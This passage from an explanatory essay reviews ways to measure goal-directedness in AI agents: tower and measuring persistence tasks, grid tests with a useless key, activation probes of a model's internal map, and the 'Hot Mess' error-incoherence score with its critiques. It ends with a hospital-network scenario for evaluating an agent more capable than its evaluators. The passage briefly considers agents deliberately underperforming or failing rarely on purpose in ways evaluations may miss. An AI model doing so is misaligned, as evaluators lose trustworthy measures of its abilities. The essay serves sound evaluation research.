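To measure effort more directly, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower from 15 blocks and made it collapse once it reached a certain height. A model could then give up or start again. They also measured persistence by counting the readings a model took in the block-measuring subtask, where each further reading improves the estimate less. For an 8 cm block, a second reading reduces the standard error of the average from 0.80 to 0.57 cm, while the 100th reduces it by only 0.0004 cm.

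Psychologists use similar tests on people. In a progress ratio task, each reward is the same size but takes more work than the last, and the researcher records when the person stops. In the anagram persistence test, people try to make words from sets of letters, and some of the sets can't form any word.

Both tests ranked the eight models in roughly the same order as the main measure of goal-directedness, except for the Gemini models on the falling tower and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the number of readings. This agreement suggests that the tests share something beyond block-building skill, since taking another reading requires almost no such skill.

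However, a language model can also repeat an action because it is stuck in a loop. Weaker models sometimes did this in the measuring task, so Everitt and colleagues compared the median number of readings instead of the mean. If a model takes 3, 4, 5, 5 and 90 readings in five runs, its mean is 21.4 and its median is 5. In the study, the means showed a much weaker trend than the medians. The median works as long as loops are rare, but a model that looped in most runs would still look extremely persistent.

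A count of attempts has no maximum in principle, but this experiment effectively set one. The researchers excluded runs that went on too long, usually beyond about 100 steps, so they would have excluded a model that deliberately took 200 readings along with runs stuck in loops.

A more persistent agent isn't always more goal-directed. If a tower falls at the same height every time, a more intelligent agent will realize sooner that rebuilding is pointless, and stop. Simply counting attempts would wrongly rank that agent as less goal-directed.

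Researchers could deal with both problems by varying whether persistence helps. They might let some towers stand on the second attempt and make others impossible to finish, with clues the agent could use to distinguish them. They could also tell the agent the block's exact height halfway through the measuring task. An agent that was measuring to find the height will stop, while one stuck in a loop will probably carry on. Psychologists use a related test called instrumental devaluation, in which they make a reward worthless and see whether the subject keeps working for it.

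### A key with no door

Arghal and colleagues tested how OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B responded to changes in the grid experiment described earlier. They first reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes shouldn't matter, because they leave the shortest route the same length. Across 300 pairs of original and altered grids, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in performance.

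This kind of test compares an agent's performance on two versions of a task, such as a grid and its mirror image, so a weak agent can pass as easily as a strong one. Evaluators don't need to know the best route, only that the two versions are equally hard. However, an agent that moves at random also does equally well on both, so evaluators also need to test changes that a goal-directed agent should respond to.

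A locked door is one such change. When a door blocked the way to the goal, GPT-OSS-20B fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

In a third kind of grid, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3% of runs, but would have done so in at most about half if it had no preference between the routes. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs on these grids and 75.5% on matching grids without a key, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each kind.

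Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games and didn't fully suppress the association. Measuring only how often the model reached the goal would not have revealed this, because the model's success rate was 98.9% in the grids with a useless key and no door.

These comparisons also have a ceiling, which is a perfect response to every change. A system far more capable than its evaluators could reach that ceiling and get the same result as one that is merely reliable. But unlike the share of optimal moves, these comparisons don't penalize an agent for finding a better route than the evaluators know, as long as the evaluators can recognize that it reached the goal.

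### The grid inside the model

An agent may take a wrong turn because it isn't heading for the goal or because it is mistaken about where the goal is. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues tried to read the model's beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from the activations what each square of the grid contained. The predictions for all the squares formed a map of the grid as the model apparently represented it.

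The probe's maps were imprecise. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids. The researchers then worked out the optimal moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were not optimal on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map.

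The next table divides up all the moves for the smallest and largest grids, calculated from the published rates.

| The move was optimal on | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% |
| The real grid only | 9% | 13% |
| The decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

On the large grids, 21% of moves were wrong, and mistaken beliefs could account for more than half of them. An evaluator who looked only at the real grid might have attributed all of these errors to weak goal-directedness.

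But just as many moves on the large grids were right on the real grid and wrong on the decoded map. If the decoded map accurately showed the model's beliefs, the model must have chosen these moves by mistake and been right by luck. More likely, the model knew things the probe didn't recover, especially because the researchers read the maps before the model had reasoned about its move. Some wrong moves will also match an inaccurate map by chance. The 57.9% is therefore good evidence that some errors come from mistaken beliefs, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

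Arghal and colleagues also allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal. This explained more moves than the real grid did, but it makes the test easier to pass, because almost any move would head towards a goal if goals were allowed in enough places.

The researchers could also partly decode the model's plans. After the model had reasoned, a second probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the model's next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model had some information about where it was going, but far too little for evaluators to rely on the decoded plans.

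How the model uses this information is also unclear. Replacing the activations in a single layer with those from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved didn't change the model's choice in any of 456 runs, while replacing them in all layers at once always changed it. The probes may therefore be reading information from a layer where the model stores it but doesn't depend on it.

Judging an agent by its own beliefs would help most when those beliefs are better than the evaluators'. If an agent reached its goal through a forgotten server, a decoded map that included the server would explain its route. But the probe in this study could only label squares as the agent, the goal, a wall, an open space or padding, because the researchers trained it on only those labels. It couldn't have revealed a server or anything else they hadn't thought of. The comparison also has a ceiling of 100%, and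 evaluators still need a planner that can find the best moves on the decoded map.

These results come from one fairly small model on simple grids. When the researchers hid parts of the grid, even the more advanced GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and headed for known dead ends, so the researchers left partly hidden grids for later work.

### Making the same mistake twice

If an agent pursues the wrong goal, it should tend to fail in the same way each time, while a confused agent should fail in different ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turn this idea into a score. They give a model the same task about 30 times and divide its errors into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

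error-incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means that the errors are completely consistent, and a score near 1 means that they are almost entirely random.

The researchers tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini on science questions, software repair and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but considerably more incoherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones.

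Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments on reasoning length don't establish this. The strongest of them compares attempts at the same question, but a model may reason for longer on some attempts because it is less certain, in which case the length wouldn't be the cause.

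In software repair, suppose a model's code passes a given test in a share p of attempts. Bias² is then (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to 1 − p. The error-incoherence on that test, which is the variance's share of this total, is therefore p, so it approaches 1 as errors become rare. The table applies this calculation to sets of tests.

| System | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
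| Fails every test every time | 100% | 0% |
| Passes each test half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Passes each test 99% of the time | 1% | 99% |
| Always passes 99 tests in 100 and always fails the other | 1% | 0% |
| Passes each valid test 99% of the time, but 5% of tests reject correct code | 6% | 16% |

The third and fourth systems make equally few errors, and the score correctly distinguishes random slips from a consistent failure, so it can still be informative about a very accurate system. But it rates the third system as almost perfectly incoherent even though that system does the right thing 99% of the time. The forum user RobertM makes a similar objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), and adds that a rock would count as extremely coherent.

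The last row shows what can go wrong when a system is better than its reference. It shows the third system again, but with faulty tests that count its consistently correct code as consistently wrong. Its error-incoherence falls from 99% to 16%, so it seems to be pursuing a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys contain no errors, an approximation that gets worse as the system makes fewer errors of its own.

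As systems improve, there are also fewer failures to measure. If a system fails once in 10,000 attempts, researchers who run 500 tasks 30 times each, with one test per task, can expect one or two failures in total. A single failure among a task's 30 attempts gives a score of 97%, whether it was a random slip or a rare but deliberate act. If the system never fails, the formula divides zero by zero.

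A consistent error does not show that a system has the wrong goal, because the system may lack the ability to do better. RobertM makes this point about an experiment in which small models tried to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a curved surface. Inconsistency can also be deliberate because, as a commenter on the post notes, the best strategy in some games is to vary one's moves at random.

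A member of the research team agreed in the same discussion that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. That name describes the measure well. Because the measure only captures how errors are divided, it has no ceiling on capability, but it also doesn't measure how strongly a system pursues any goal.

### Changing the route and watching the result

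No single measure here would be enough for a system stronger than its evaluators, but evaluators could combine the useful parts of several. The best starting point is to test whether the system keeps reaching the same result when they change its circumstances because, as Yudkowsky argues, ascribing a goal to something is most useful when we can't predict its steps but can still predict where it will end up.

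Suppose an AI agent has to keep a hospital's booking system running, and it understands the computer network far better than its evaluators do. They can't judge its individual repairs, but they can easily check whether patients can book. The evaluators make many copies of the network and break a different part of each one. In some copies they also rename the servers, which shouldn't matter. In others they tell the agent halfway through that the hospital is closing the booking system, which should make it stop.

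An agent that restores bookings by many different routes, ignores the new names and stops after the announcement that its work is no longer needed gives strong evidence of goal-directedness. An agent stuck in a loop would carry on after the announcement, and one that had memorized a single repair would fail when the fault changed. Evaluators could use optimisation power to weigh the evidence. If a basic repair script restores bookings one time in eight, each success by the agent counts as 3 bits of optimisation power. When the agent fails, evaluators could probe its activations for signs that it was mistaken about the network, but the probes are imprecise, so this should only be supporting evidence.

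Once the agent restores bookings every time, evaluators can extend the scale with harder faults. A higher score could then come from greater skill instead of greater effort, and a failure could again mean either that the agent couldn't solve the problem or that it didn't try hard enough. Evaluators could repeat the failed cases with more time or, as in the tower task, with an encouraging prompt. If the agent succeeds much more often with encouragement alone, it probably hadn't been using its full ability. If it still fails, they can't tell which explanation is right.
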